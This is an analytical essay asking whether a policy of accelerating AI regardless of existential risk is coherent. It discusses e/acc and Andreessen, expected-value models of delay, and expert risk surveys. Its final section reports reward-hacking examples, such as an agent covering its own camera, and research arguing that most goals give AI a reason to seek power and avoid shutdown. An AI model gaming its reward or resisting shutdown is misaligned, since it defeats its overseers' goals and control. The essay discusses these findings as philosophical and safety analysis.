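# Whether a policy of accelerating technology without regard to risk can be coherent

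## What does acceleration without regard to risk mean, and who defends it?

Accelerationism, as the technology industry now uses the term, is the view that technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, should advance as fast as possible. Its best-known form is effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun in 2022 that wants technology to advance through markets with as little restraint as possible. Its opponents worry about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of an equally complete and permanent loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Accelerationists often reply that fear of catastrophe should not slow the work. Taken literally, this means that the size of the danger makes no difference to what people ought to do. Whether accelerationism is coherent, given the reasons people have for wanting technology,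 depends largely on which version is meant, because the name covers at least three positions.

Unconditional acceleration is the policy of speeding up technology whatever the probability of existential catastrophe. Risk-weighing acceleration also favours speed, but only because its supporters judge that the benefits outweigh the risks. In the simplest version, they favour speed as long as its expected benefit, B, is greater than pL, where p is the added probability of catastrophe and L is the loss if it happens. The unconditional policy does not depend on p. A third policy, differential technological development, speeds up protective technologies and slows down dangerous ones instead of changing the pace of everything.

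An accelerationist who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion and one who doesn't care about catastrophe will oppose the same regulations and fund the same laboratories. Some probability of catastrophe, perhaps a very high one, would change the mind of the first, who weighs risk, but not the second, whose accelerationism is unconditional. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, clearly weighs risk. Longtermists hold that effects on the very distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The post argues that nobody can predict such effects with any confidence, so near-term gains such as prosperity and new products deserve more of the weight. Better predictions could overturn that argument.

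Descriptions of the movement tend to conflate the two policies. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, sums up e/acc as the belief in pushing forward "at all costs, because the hypothetical upside far outweighs the risks". Pushing forward "at all costs" is the unconditional policy, but the reason given for it depends on weighing risks and so can't justify the policy in every case. If the upside outweighs the risks today, it might not after the next discovery, and then the costs would matter again.

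### The defenders and their texts

The word "accelerationism" is older than e/acc. Benjamin Noys, who coined it as a critic, recalls in *The Corpse of Accelerationism* (2025) a cultural movement that embraced technology to break through to a future beyond capitalism. The British philosopher Nick Land took the idea in the opposite direction. In *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017), he describes capitalism as a runaway feedback loop in which commerce and industry drive each other's growth. "It grows in order to grow," he writes, and mankind is its "temporary host, not its master."

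No outcome for human beings could count against a process described in those terms, which puts Land closer than anyone else here to the unconditional position. It is less clear that he is recommending a policy. He thinks that society's ability to make decisions of this kind is collapsing, and a policy needs somebody to adopt it. (Land also mentions a school of younger writers called "Unconditional Accelerationism". The adjective there marks their distance from both the left-wing and the right-wing branches of the movement, and has nothing to do with probabilities of catastrophe.)

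E/acc grew out of late-night Twitter conversations among mostly pseudonymous engineers during the Covid pandemic. Nadia Asparouhova (2024), in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, dates its announcement to a May 2022 tweet by an account named Beff Jezos. The name e/acc is a jab at effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of EA's members worry about AI. Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and now runs a chip company, Extropic. By then several well-known investors had added "e/acc" to their online names. One of Jezos's posts, which Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) reprints, shows the movement's tone: "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us."

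*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), written with bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, set out the reasoning behind the slogans in July 2022. It begins with thermodynamics and infers that the universe favours ever larger and smarter civilisations. Several passages support the unconditional reading. Effective accelerationism, they write, aims to follow the "will of the universe", means "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process", and has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". People do not normally adjust their faith as estimates of danger change, and those with no allegiance to biology have no special reason to mind if biological humans disappear.

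But other passages in the same notes only make sense if some outcomes would be bad. Jezos and bayeslord argue that markets adapt to a new technology better than regulators do, which is a claim about what works. They tell readers not to worry that AI will produce "zombie" intelligences, clever but without consciousness, because evolution would put such things at a disadvantage. That reassurance would be pointless unless a universe of zombies counted as a failure. They also want to preserve "the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence itself". So although Jezos and bayeslord are indifferent to who carries civilisation forward, they do want someone to, and an event that left neither humans nor machines would be a disaster by their standards too.

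Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the early web browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave these ideas their widest audience. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, names Beff Jezos and bayeslord among the movement's "patron saints" and borrows Land's phrase "the techno-capital machine". Under the heading "The Enemy", he lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names under which a "demoralization campaign" has run for six decades. He wants to abandon the Precautionary Principle, roughly the rule that a new technology should be held back until there is good reason to think it safe. "We believe in risk, in leaps into the unknown," he writes. He holds that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and he calls allowing such deaths "a form of murder".

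The murder passage, which critics are most likely to quote, on its face allows no exception when the danger is high, but it assumes that AI would save people. Someone who objects to delay because people would die as a result is judging the policy by its effect on lives, and must also count any deaths that AI causes.

Much of the rest of the manifesto supports only the weaker reading. Andreessen wants material abundance for everyone and a population of 50 billion or more. He insists that the machines "work for us". He believes in "not Utopia, but also not Apocalypse", and promises to explain to worried people that their fears are "unwarranted". He is denying that the danger is real, which he wouldn't need to do if he thought it irrelevant. The fairest reading is probably that he does weigh risk and puts the probability of catastrophe close to zero, although he writes as if he had never estimated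 it. He never says what should happen if the fears are warranted.

The founders of e/acc have objected to being read as favoring acceleration without regard to risk. Asparouhova reports that Jezos and bayeslord have repeatedly endorsed work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human welfare. Bayeslord called such "reliability engineering" valuable, but also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

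Verdon went further in a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, saying that the Jezos persona was a deliberate exaggeration. Wherever he himself stood between safety and unfettered speed, he had taken the extreme opposite to prevailing opinion in order to counterbalance it. He still defends the slogan "accelerate or die", but on grounds of survival. He argues that those who stand still lose out to those who don't, and that a civilisation that keeps advancing will be able to deflect asteroids. He says he aims to maximise "the coherence time of civilization", meaning how long it holds together. He compares accelerationists to investors who take "calculated risks" and see their wealth compound. However, such investors assess the risks first, and don't invest when the calculation is unfavourable.

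Verdon, too, wants to avoid a catastrophe. He told Hsu that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI power, and he described a world government that uses a single dominant AI to manufacture its subjects' consent. He would "rather die" than let that happen. If such a regime were permanent, it would meet the definition of existential risk, so Verdon is weighing one existential risk against another. He also allows that some regulation of AI might be acceptable one day, though he thinks none is best "for now". Only a kind of fatalism remains of the unconditional position. Humans may modify themselves, merge with machines or give way to them, and Verdon says he is at peace with all of these outcomes because nobody can stop them.

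Andreessen's firm, a16z, has kept the argument in circulation. On 1 January 2026 it re-released a conversation about the manifesto, Horowitz and Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023). In April it posted *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), in which Verdon and Vitalik Buterin debate whether anyone can or should steer AI progress. Buterin, founder of the Ethereum blockchain, argues for a more selective policy called d/acc. The programme notes to the original broadcast, the a16z crypto show's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, define e/acc as "pushing progress forward as quickly as possible" and do not mention what might count as a reason to stop.

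Andreessen has lately talked more about obstacles than about enemies. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026), whose title uses the industry's slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe, discusses productivity and industrial policy. In it, Andreessen argues that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, including regulation. A supporter of any of the three policies could agree with that.

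These views are influential in Washington. According to a New York Times count cited in Spider's Web's Polish profile of Andreessen, *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), his firm and its two founders were together the largest disclosed donor of the 2026 election cycle, giving over $115 million.

Few people publicly endorse unconditional acceleration. It still deserves examination, both because of the slogans and because someone who sets the probability of catastrophe at zero and refuses ever to revise it will always act as the unconditional policy directs.

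### Some vocabulary for the danger

The hazard rate is the probability per unit of time that an existential catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. An old refrigerator's monthly hazard rate is the chance that it breaks down this month, given that it was still running at the end of last month. If that chance is 1% every month, the refrigerator has about an 89% chance of lasting the year. Adding up the hazard rate over all future time gives the cumulative risk, and the larger it is, the lower the chance of long-term survival. A civilisation whose hazard rate stayed constant for ever, even at a tiny level, would almost certainly perish. To have a real chance of lasting indefinitely, it has to keep lowering the rate fast enough that the cumulative risk stays finite.

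The effect of acceleration also depends on where the danger comes from. State risk persists for as long as civilisation stays at a given level of technology, while transition risk comes from developing or deploying a new technology. A driver stopped on the hard shoulder of a motorway faces a state risk, because every extra minute there is another minute in which a lorry might drift out of its lane. She faces a transition risk when she pulls back out into fast traffic, and that risk depends on how carefully she does it and hardly at all on how long she has been waiting. Haste reduces state risk but may well increase transition risk.

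Another question is whose loss counts. On a person-affecting view, we judge outcomes by how they affect particular people, here those alive now. On an impersonal view, we also count the welfare of people who might come to exist. Suppose that everyone on Earth died painlessly tonight. On the person-affecting view, the loss is some eight billion lives cut short. On the impersonal view, it also includes all the good lives that would have followed, possibly for millions of years. Andreessen draws on both views without separating them when he appeals to the patients who die waiting for a cure, who are particular people, and to the 50 billion people, most of whom do not yet exist.

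### Three ways for a policy to fail

Critics who call accelerationism incoherent don't always specify the fault they have in mind, and there are three quite different candidates.

A policy may contradict itself, meaning that nobody could follow all of its instructions under any circumstances. An example is "Never slow down because of risk, and slow down when the risk passes 10%." A policy may also be self-defeating, meaning that following it achieves the aims that justify it less well than some available alternative would. Logic alone can't show that a policy is self-defeating, because that depends on facts about the world. Finally, a policy may be consistent and effective but have unacceptable aims. The disagreement is then moral, and evidence about how well the policy serves those aims won't settle it.

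A father who wants to be home before his daughter falls asleep might adopt the rule of driving as fast as the car will go, whatever the chance of a crash. The rule doesn't contradict his aim, since he can follow it and still get home, and on an empty, dry road it may get him there sooner. On an icy road, it makes him less likely to see his daughter at all. The rule is still consistent with his aim but no longer serves it, because of ice he could have found out about. He might reply that the road isn't icy, or that the brakes don't work anyway. Both replies are relevant, but in giving either one he assumes that a crash would matter.

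Andreessen wants to accelerate technology in order to bring about abundance and billions of future people. Most readers will find nothing wrong with those goals, so the dispute with him is mainly about how to reach them. Land is closer to valuing acceleration for its own sake. The risk of never reaching Andreessen's goals gives him no reason to slow down, although he might care that a catastrophe could also end acceleration.

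## Why is the policy said to defeat itself?

The usual objection to unconditional acceleration is that ignoring danger may be a bad way to reach accelerationists' own goals. It therefore doesn't rely on any moral principle they reject.

1. People want technology to advance quickly for the sake of certain goods, such as cures, abundance or a larger population.
2. Those goods need a civilisation that survives to produce and enjoy them.
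3. Some technologies may end that civilisation, and the speed at which people develop them affects the chance that they will.
4. Anyone who wants a goal has reason to take account of whatever changes the chance of reaching it.
5. So anyone who wants speed for the sake of those goods has reason to take account of the chance of catastrophe when deciding how fast to go.

This conclusion leaves open how large the chance of extinction is and whether someone who takes it into account should slow down. But it still conflicts with unconditional acceleration, which calls for the same speed whether that chance is 60% or one in a billion.

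Suppose two planners both want abundance and billions of future people, but only one of them weighs risk. While the danger is low, she can do whatever the other planner does. She acts differently only when she judges that slowing down would bring more of what they both want. If her estimates are any good, she does better on average in those cases and equally well in all the others. The planner who ignores risk gives up the option of slowing down and gains nothing in return.

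### What kind of defeat

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) defined when a theory that gives people aims is self-defeating. It is directly self-defeating for an individual if, by following it successfully, he is certain to cause those aims to be achieved less well than if he had not. It is indirectly self-defeating if trying to achieve the aims causes them, on the whole, to be achieved less well. Both kinds have collective versions, in which the aims are achieved less well when everybody in a group follows the theory.

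The policy can't be called directly self-defeating. Direct self-defeat requires certainty that following a policy will set back its own aim, and a policy that runs a 10% risk of extinction still has a 90% chance of turning out well. Parfit also shows that a theory can't be directly self-defeating if it gives everyone the same aim and tells each person to do whatever best achieves it, because people whose acts together produce the best outcome have, by definition, followed the theory. "Bring about the most abundant and populous future" is such a theory and a fair statement of much of what Andreessen wants. Somebody who slows AI down because that is the surest way to 50 billion flourishing people is following that theory.

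The fault therefore lies in the rule that accelerationists have attached to their aims, not in the aims themselves. Parfit discusses a similar case, the theory that each person should make his own life go as well as possible. A person can be worse off for being someone who never acts against his own interests. Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight and he offers the only passing driver a reward for taking him home. He can't lie convincingly, and both of them know that paying will be against his interests once he is home, so the driver leaves him there. Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory, because under the theory itself, he should become more trustworthy if he can. The theory is no more at fault if he doesn't than a doctor is when a patient ignores advice to move to a healthier climate and dies.

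In the same way, the goal of an abundant future tells its followers to drop any rule that makes such a future less likely, including the rule of never slowing down for risk. (*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008), an article in the Journal of Moral Philosophy, resists Parfit's lenient verdict on theories of this kind. If that is right, some of the blame may spread from the rule to the theory behind it.)

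Parfit sets aside failures that come from incompetence. A thief who steals whenever he thinks he won't be caught, and is often caught, has shown only that he is bad at pursuing his interests. Similarly, an accelerationist follows a sensible policy badly if she weighs the risk, puts it at 1% when it is really 30%, and helps to cause a disaster. But someone who follows unconditional acceleration perfectly goes ahead even when she knows that the risk is 30%.

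The desert story also suggests the best defence of the rule. Trustworthy people sometimes act against their interests, yet they are better off for being trustworthy. Similarly, perhaps societies weigh risks so badly, through panic and bureaucracy, that they would do better never to weigh them. Verdon's defence of his Beff Jezos persona as a counterweight comes close to this argument. The argument is reasonable, but it works only while the benefits of the technologies that timid regulators would otherwise have blocked outweigh the harm from the catastrophes the rule allows. Someone who adopts the rule for that reason has already weighed the risk once, and has reason to weigh it again if the danger grows.

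Collective self-defeat matters more for companies and governments. Parfit uses the arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example. Each side may do better by secretly developing new weapons, whatever the other does, although both end up worse off than if neither had. He doubts that the real arms race fitted this pattern exactly, because the two powers faced the same choice repeatedly and could respond to each other. Where the pattern does hold, he thinks that self-interest has not failed in its own terms, because each side got the best result it could by its own choice. A laboratory that races only for its own profit could make the same defence, but an accelerationist who claims to speak for civilisation can't, because he has given everyone one shared aim and has to answer for how well their combined efforts serve it.

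The fourth premise, about taking account of whatever changes the chance of success, covers small chances too. Parfit imagines nuclear engineers who disregard any chance of one in a million or less. Suppose that each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance per day of a failure that causes a catastrophe. That risk is negligible for one component on one day, but with many components and many reactors, the engineers will soon have run it a million times. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 63%. Parfit thinks that when the stakes are very high, or the same chance recurs very often, people should count even a tiny chance at its true size.

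He has in mind a calculation of expected benefit, in which each possible gain or loss is weighted by its probability. An act with a 90% chance of bringing a benefit B and a 10% chance of losing something worth 2B has an expected benefit of 0.9B − 0.2B, or 0.7B. Acceleration can be a good bet in the same way, depending on how much a catastrophe would destroy and how much would be lost by delaying.

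### The price of a delay

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated both, starting with the case for hurry. Stars are burning whether or not anyone uses their energy, and an advanced civilisation could use it to support worthwhile lives. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10^13 stars. Bostrom used estimates that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain performs about 10^17. Multiplying the first two figures and dividing by the third gives about 10^38 simulated human lives that could be lived each century, so each century of delay in colonising the supercluster forgoes that many, or roughly 10^29 per second.

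A more cautious estimate does not assume that a computer could house a person. If an average star could support ten billion biological humans, each second of delay in colonisation still loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Few other good deeds could do as much good as bringing colonisation forward by one second.

Bostrom argues that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last for years or decades. An existential catastrophe would lose all the billions of years. For a utilitarian, he writes, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He advises utilitarians to replace "maximise expected utility" with the simpler maxim "Minimize existential risk!" Others can partly accept his argument if they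 think that more good lives make the world better and don't heavily discount future lives.

Bostrom doesn't show how he reaches the 10 million years, but a simple model reproduces it. Suppose that a civilisation which develops a dangerous technology now survives with probability S and then enjoys a future of L years, all of equal value. (L is a length of time here, and no longer the loss in the formula pL.) If it doesn't survive, it gets nothing. Its expected future is S × L good years. Now suppose that waiting d years would raise the chance of survival by D but take d years off the good future. The expected future becomes (S + D) × (L − d), and waiting is worthwhile as long as

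(S + D)(L − d) ≥ S·L.

Multiplying out and subtracting S·L from both sides leaves L·D ≥ (S + D)·d, so the longest delay worth accepting is

d = L·D / (S + D).

If the chance of survival is 90% and waiting would raise it to 91%, then S = 0.9 and D = 0.01. With a future of a billion years, the longest acceptable delay is 10 million divided by 0.91, or about 11 million years. With a future of 40 years, it is 0.4 divided by 0.91, or about 0.44 years (a little over five months).

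Bostrom estimates that extinction would take, on average, 40 years of life from each person now alive. The odds are the same in both cases, and one percentage point of safety is worth about 1.1% of the future. The acceptable delay shrinks from 11 million years to five months only because one future is 25 million times as long as the other. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a two-year pause that added one percentage point of safety. The person counting the longer future would find the pause overwhelmingly worthwhile, while the other would find it more than four times too long.

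The model treats the years of waiting as worthless, which counts against delay. If life during the wait is instead safe and half as good as life afterwards, the divisor falls from 0.91 to 0.41. The acceptable delay then grows to about 24 million years on the long horizon and just under one year on the short one, so it still depends almost entirely on the horizon.

D measures how much safety is gained by waiting, not how dangerous the technology is. If the chance of catastrophe is 50% and another year of work would leave it at 50%, then under the model there would be no reason to wait that year. It might then be better never to build the technology, if life without it is good enough. A high estimate of the risk therefore doesn't justify a pause by itself, and critics of acceleration also have to say what people would do with the time.

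Bostrom is more hesitant when he turns to the person-affecting view. If nobody now alive will live to see the colonisation of space, each of them would lose those 40 years to extinction. That is a huge loss, but he puts it in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it wouldn't automatically come first. He adds that medicine might one day halt ageing, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs in our time below, say, 1%. People now alive might then also have an astronomically good future to lose, but some of them will die each year before it arrives. They therefore have reason to want both speed and safety, and must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. Andreessen's appeal to patients who could have been saved is most persuasive in this case, and Bostrom returned to the same balance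 in a 2026 paper.

Twenty years after *Astronomical Waste*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, used its comparison to argue against accelerationists in the technology industry. They describe a "techno-utopian" outlook that treats AI as the next step towards humanity's destiny among the stars, and write that its logic "collapses on itself when engaged on its own terms". If humanity loses one galaxy for each year it delays AI, it could lose the whole cosmos by going extinct. Suppose that a billion galaxies are within reach. Then, at the odds used above, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth giving up about eleven million of them.

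This argument seems right against anyone who wants to hurry for the sake of the galaxies, but it has much less force against someone who wants to hurry because her father has cancer. Hendrycks and colleagues also go beyond what the comparison supports when they recommend developing AI slowly until existential risk is negligible, for example under 0.001% per century. Weighing delay against risk doesn't produce a fixed threshold. With a billion good years at stake, waiting another year is worthwhile if it adds about one in a billion to the chance of survival. That could justify waiting long after the risk had fallen below their threshold, or going ahead while it was still well above the threshold if waiting had stopped helping.

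### What if the end moves too?

Bostrom's trade-off arises because haste makes catastrophe more likely. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues separately that acceleration can do harm even if it leaves the chance of eventual catastrophe unchanged. He imagines a burst of activity that moves everything forward by one year, including science, the economy and moral standards, so that humanity reaches each later stage a year early. Since life has tended to improve, everyone from then on would seem to benefit. The overall value of the burst depends on whether it also changes the date when humanity eventually ends.

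Suppose that humanity has five years left and that they are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 15 |
| A year ahead, fixed end | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 |
| A year ahead, end moves too | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | none | 14 |

If an asteroid is due at the end of the fifth year whatever anyone does, the burst swaps a year worth 1 for a year worth 6. If humanity is going to destroy itself with an invention that it makes at the end of stage five, the burst also brings the invention forward, so people lose the year worth 1 and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, since the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

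Ord gives the general result in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*. If the date of humanity's end is fixed, a small advance gains roughly the value of a year at the end minus the value of a year now, multiplied by the length of the advance. If the advance brings the end forward by the same amount, it loses the value of a year now, multiplied by the length of the advance. Neither figure grows with the length of humanity's future, which is why Ord thinks advancing progress can matter much less than preventing extinction.

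The death of the sun or an asteroid strike would come at the same time however fast we progressed. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow decay into bureaucracy would probably come sooner if progress were faster. Ord doesn't try to say which kind of end is likelier, and he insists that he isn't arguing against progress, but he complains that its defenders rarely ask which kind it will be. They have good historical evidence that progress has made lives longer and richer, but that evidence doesn't show whether progress is also bringing the end closer. He suggests that economists tend to miss the problem because their models often run for ever. In such a model, people can keep borrowing from the next year without ever having to repay the debt, which reminds Ord of a Ponzi scheme.

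Accelerationists usually want a permanently faster pace, and the stakes of that, unlike those of a single burst, grow with the length of the future. If progress runs 1% faster forever and the end comes at a set stage of development, humanity passes through the same stages but spends about 1% less time in each, so it loses about 1% of the value its future would have held. Ord adds that many apparent changes of pace only bring forward something that was coming anyway. Farming, for instance, arose independently in at least five parts of the world, so the first farmers probably only made it start earlier.

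These results hold for a simple model. But Ord notes that jumping a year ahead may be worthwhile if it lets a civilisation avoid the danger it would have faced during that year. Models in which faster growth lowers total risk build on that possibility.

The most direct reply to Ord is a blog post, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*. It argues that a civilisation that lasts until the stars go out has probably spread widely, governed itself well and had a long time to improve, while one that kills itself was probably confined to a single planet and badly run. Most of the value therefore lies in futures with a fixed end, and faster progress helps in those futures. The post concludes that people should bet on progress even if the two kinds of ending are equally likely.

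The figures in the table support that bet. A year's advance gains 5 if the end is fixed and loses 1 if it moves, so at even odds the expected gain is 2. The advance is worth making if the chance of a fixed end is greater than one in six. More generally, that chance has to exceed the value of a year now divided by the value of the extra year at the end. If the extra year would be ten times as good as this one, any chance above 10% is enough. Anyone who expects the future to be far better than the present will find this condition easy to meet.

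But the post also describes how its own bet could fail. If self-inflicted endings are 15 times as likely as the other kind, and the futures with a fixed end are only 10 times as valuable, slowing down is the better bet. More seriously, the bet depends on the kind of ending being settled in advance, but faster development makes a self-inflicted ending more likely, as the post also says. The possible loss is then a whole long future that would otherwise have lasted until the sun burned out, rather than one ordinary year near the beginning, so speed must again be weighed against survival.

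Another objection is that the argument ignores impatience. In the forum thread *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, one reader's first reaction was that Ord seems to use a discount rate of zero, meaning that he counts a benefit in a thousand years as fully as the same benefit today. He does, and this affects the result. Suppose that people value each year's welfare 10% less than the previous year's. The unchanged future in the table is then worth about 11.4, and the future that runs a year ahead and ends a year early is worth about 11.6. Bringing extinction forward then looks like an improvement, even though it reduces total undiscounted welfare.

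Ord accepts the arithmetic but finds the resulting case for progress troubling. He says it would amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", and would succeed only because society cares little about the people alive when the loss comes. Ord also cites experimental evidence that people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others, such as their children or future generations. Economists have good reasons to discount money, which can earn interest and is worth less to richer people, but those reasons don't apply to welfare itself. Uncertainty about whether humanity will still exist doesn't justify impatience either, since Ord would count it separately, as a probability.

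Parfit gives a domestic example of the same pattern. At any moment he serves his present aims best by not tidying up, but because he never tidies up, he achieves less at every later moment. A society that discounts the future heavily can likewise do what it most wants at every date and still end up with less, without contradicting itself. However, few accelerationists justify their cause by impatience, and it would be odd for someone who cares little about the future to want Andreessen's billions of future people.

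### Does the argument condemn waiting as well?

Andreessen wants to abandon the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that its strongest form "leads in no direction at all". This form puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk, and it requires regulation even if nobody can show that serious harm is likely. But every course of action creates some risk, including doing nothing, so this form of the principle rules out both regulating and failing to regulate.

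The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* uses arsenic in American drinking water to illustrate the problem. Experts disagreed about how dangerous low levels were, but in the worst case the arsenic might have been killing over 100 people a year. A cautious regulator would therefore tighten the limit. But a tighter limit could also kill people, for instance if it made mains water so expensive that some households went back to untested wells.

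A rule against running any avoidable risk of extinction would also defeat itself. It would forbid people to build advanced AI, because the AI might kill everyone, and forbid them not to build it, because it might have stopped an engineered plague. If the case against unconditional acceleration rested on such a rule, accelerationists could fairly dismiss the case.

The argument that the policy defeats itself requires only that people count the risk, and they can count the risks of waiting too. Suppose that going ahead now carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that ten years of safety work would cut this to 9%. Suppose also that civilisation faces other dangers in the meantime, which the new technology would remove. If those dangers carry a 0.05% chance of catastrophe each year, waiting raises the overall chance of survival from 90% to about 90.5%. If they carry a 0.2% chance each year,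 waiting lowers it to about 89.2%. The break-even point is about 0.11% a year, above which somebody who cares only about humanity's survival should want to go ahead now.

So D in the delay formula has to be the gain in survival minus any dangers the delay itself brings. Forethought's essay suggests that natural dangers will subtract little, because there is little natural extinction risk for progress to reduce. Wars, engineered diseases and other man-made threats are harder to estimate, and a serious case for speed would have to rest mainly on them.

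Sunstein's objection applies to unconditional acceleration at least as much as to its critics. An extreme precautionary rule can seem to give clear advice only because its supporters consider the dangers of acting and overlook the dangers of waiting. Supporters of unconditional acceleration consider the dangers of waiting and overlook the dangers of acting.

An argument that can recommend waiting 11 million years for one percentage point of safety may still seem mistaken, but that figure is an upper limit and assumes that no shorter delay would achieve the same safety. If ten years of work would be enough, nobody has a reason to take longer. The more serious worry is that, with so much future at stake, very small changes in very uncertain probabilities decide the matter, and a critic may doubt that anyone can estimate those probabilities at all. That doubt applies to confident forecasts of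 safety as much as to forecasts of doom.

### Where accelerationists can resist

None of this shows that AI should advance more slowly than it does. Someone who accepts every premise may still favour great speed if she thinks the danger is tiny or that waiting wouldn't reduce it. But given her aims, she can't treat the size of the danger as irrelevant.

The third premise, that some technologies may end civilisation and that speed affects the chance of this, is the most disputed. Some accelerationists reply that the danger is negligible, or too speculative to guide policy, or that society will correct its mistakes as they appear. Others accept that the danger may be real but think nobody can stop the technology, so restraint by one country or company would change nothing. A third group thinks speed reduces the danger. All these replies rely on factual claims that new evidence could undermine.

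Someone can also accept that haste is dangerous and argue that it is worth the danger. The argument then depends on whose future counts, since even a modest delay is a serious loss if only people alive today matter. This is a reason to tolerate some risk, perhaps a good deal of it, but not unlimited risk, because a catastrophe could kill those people too.

The remaining replies change the goals. Someone who values growth or intelligence for its own sake, as Land comes close to doing, doesn't need the human goods of the first premise and might mind a catastrophe only if it destroyed the machines too. Successionists, who welcome AI replacing humanity, accept that good things need a surviving civilisation but deny that it has to be human. For them, human extinction might not be a defeat, provided what came afterwards was worth having.

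## Can the danger be dismissed as small, unpredictable or self-correcting?

An accelerationist can agree that a civilisation must survive to enjoy abundance and still deny that technology threatens its survival. Andreessen does this when he calls people's fears unwarranted. If he is right, acceleration doesn't defeat its own purpose, because there is no catastrophe to bring closer. But he needs good grounds for believing that the fears are unwarranted.

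### Is the chance of catastrophe negligible?

Much of the fear of AI rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same means. Money, computers and freedom from interference will probably help an AI system whatever it is trying to do, so a very capable system might take control away from humans even though nobody gave it a hostile goal. The philosopher Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that defenders of this idea haven't shown enough to justify the fear.

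He grants that power is useful for many goals. But money is useful to him, and he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people and the rule of law. Anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that AI systems will want power so much, and care so little about anything else, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

The usual evidence for the danger is that training can give AI systems the wrong goals. Developers rewarded one agent for leaving few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another learned to open chests with keys, but then collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad accepts that such errors will continue but doubts that they will grow into catastrophes. He argues that a system that cared slightly too much about humans drinking green tea would also have the wrong goals,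 but nobody would need to fear it. He thinks that language models are much less likely to misunderstand what people want, because they learn from writing on nearly every subject. He asked one of them, GPT-4o, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

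Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems will seek power. Turner and colleagues (2021) modelled an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. The agent cannot leave the switched-off state, but other states lead to several more. If any set of rewards is shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting arrangements favour keeping more options open as favour switching off. In that sense, most goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

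Thorstad replies that nobody chooses an AI's goals by shuffling. A man who could help an old lady across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her, but the number of available crimes doesn't make him likely to commit one. Thorstad also imagines replacing the switched-off state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep for ever, so either the danger is easy to remove or counting goals is a poor way to predict behaviour.

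Thorstad seems right about the theorem. His evidence about training is less convincing, because a chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is a weak guide to what a much more capable system would do. He notes himself that a system that wanted to disempower humanity probably wouldn't announce it. He doesn't offer a probability, and a danger can be real even if an argument for it fails. An accelerationist who calls the chance negligible needs a further reason, such as evidence that training reliably gives powerful systems decent aims.

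Expert opinion doesn't support dismissing the danger as small. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey reports similar medians for differently worded questions, though one was 10%.

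More recent estimates depend heavily on how fast AI develops. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2%. The figure is 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work by 2030. A catastrophe could meet this definition and still leave most people alive, so these aren't estimates of existential risk. They are still hard to reconcile with the view that the danger is negligible.

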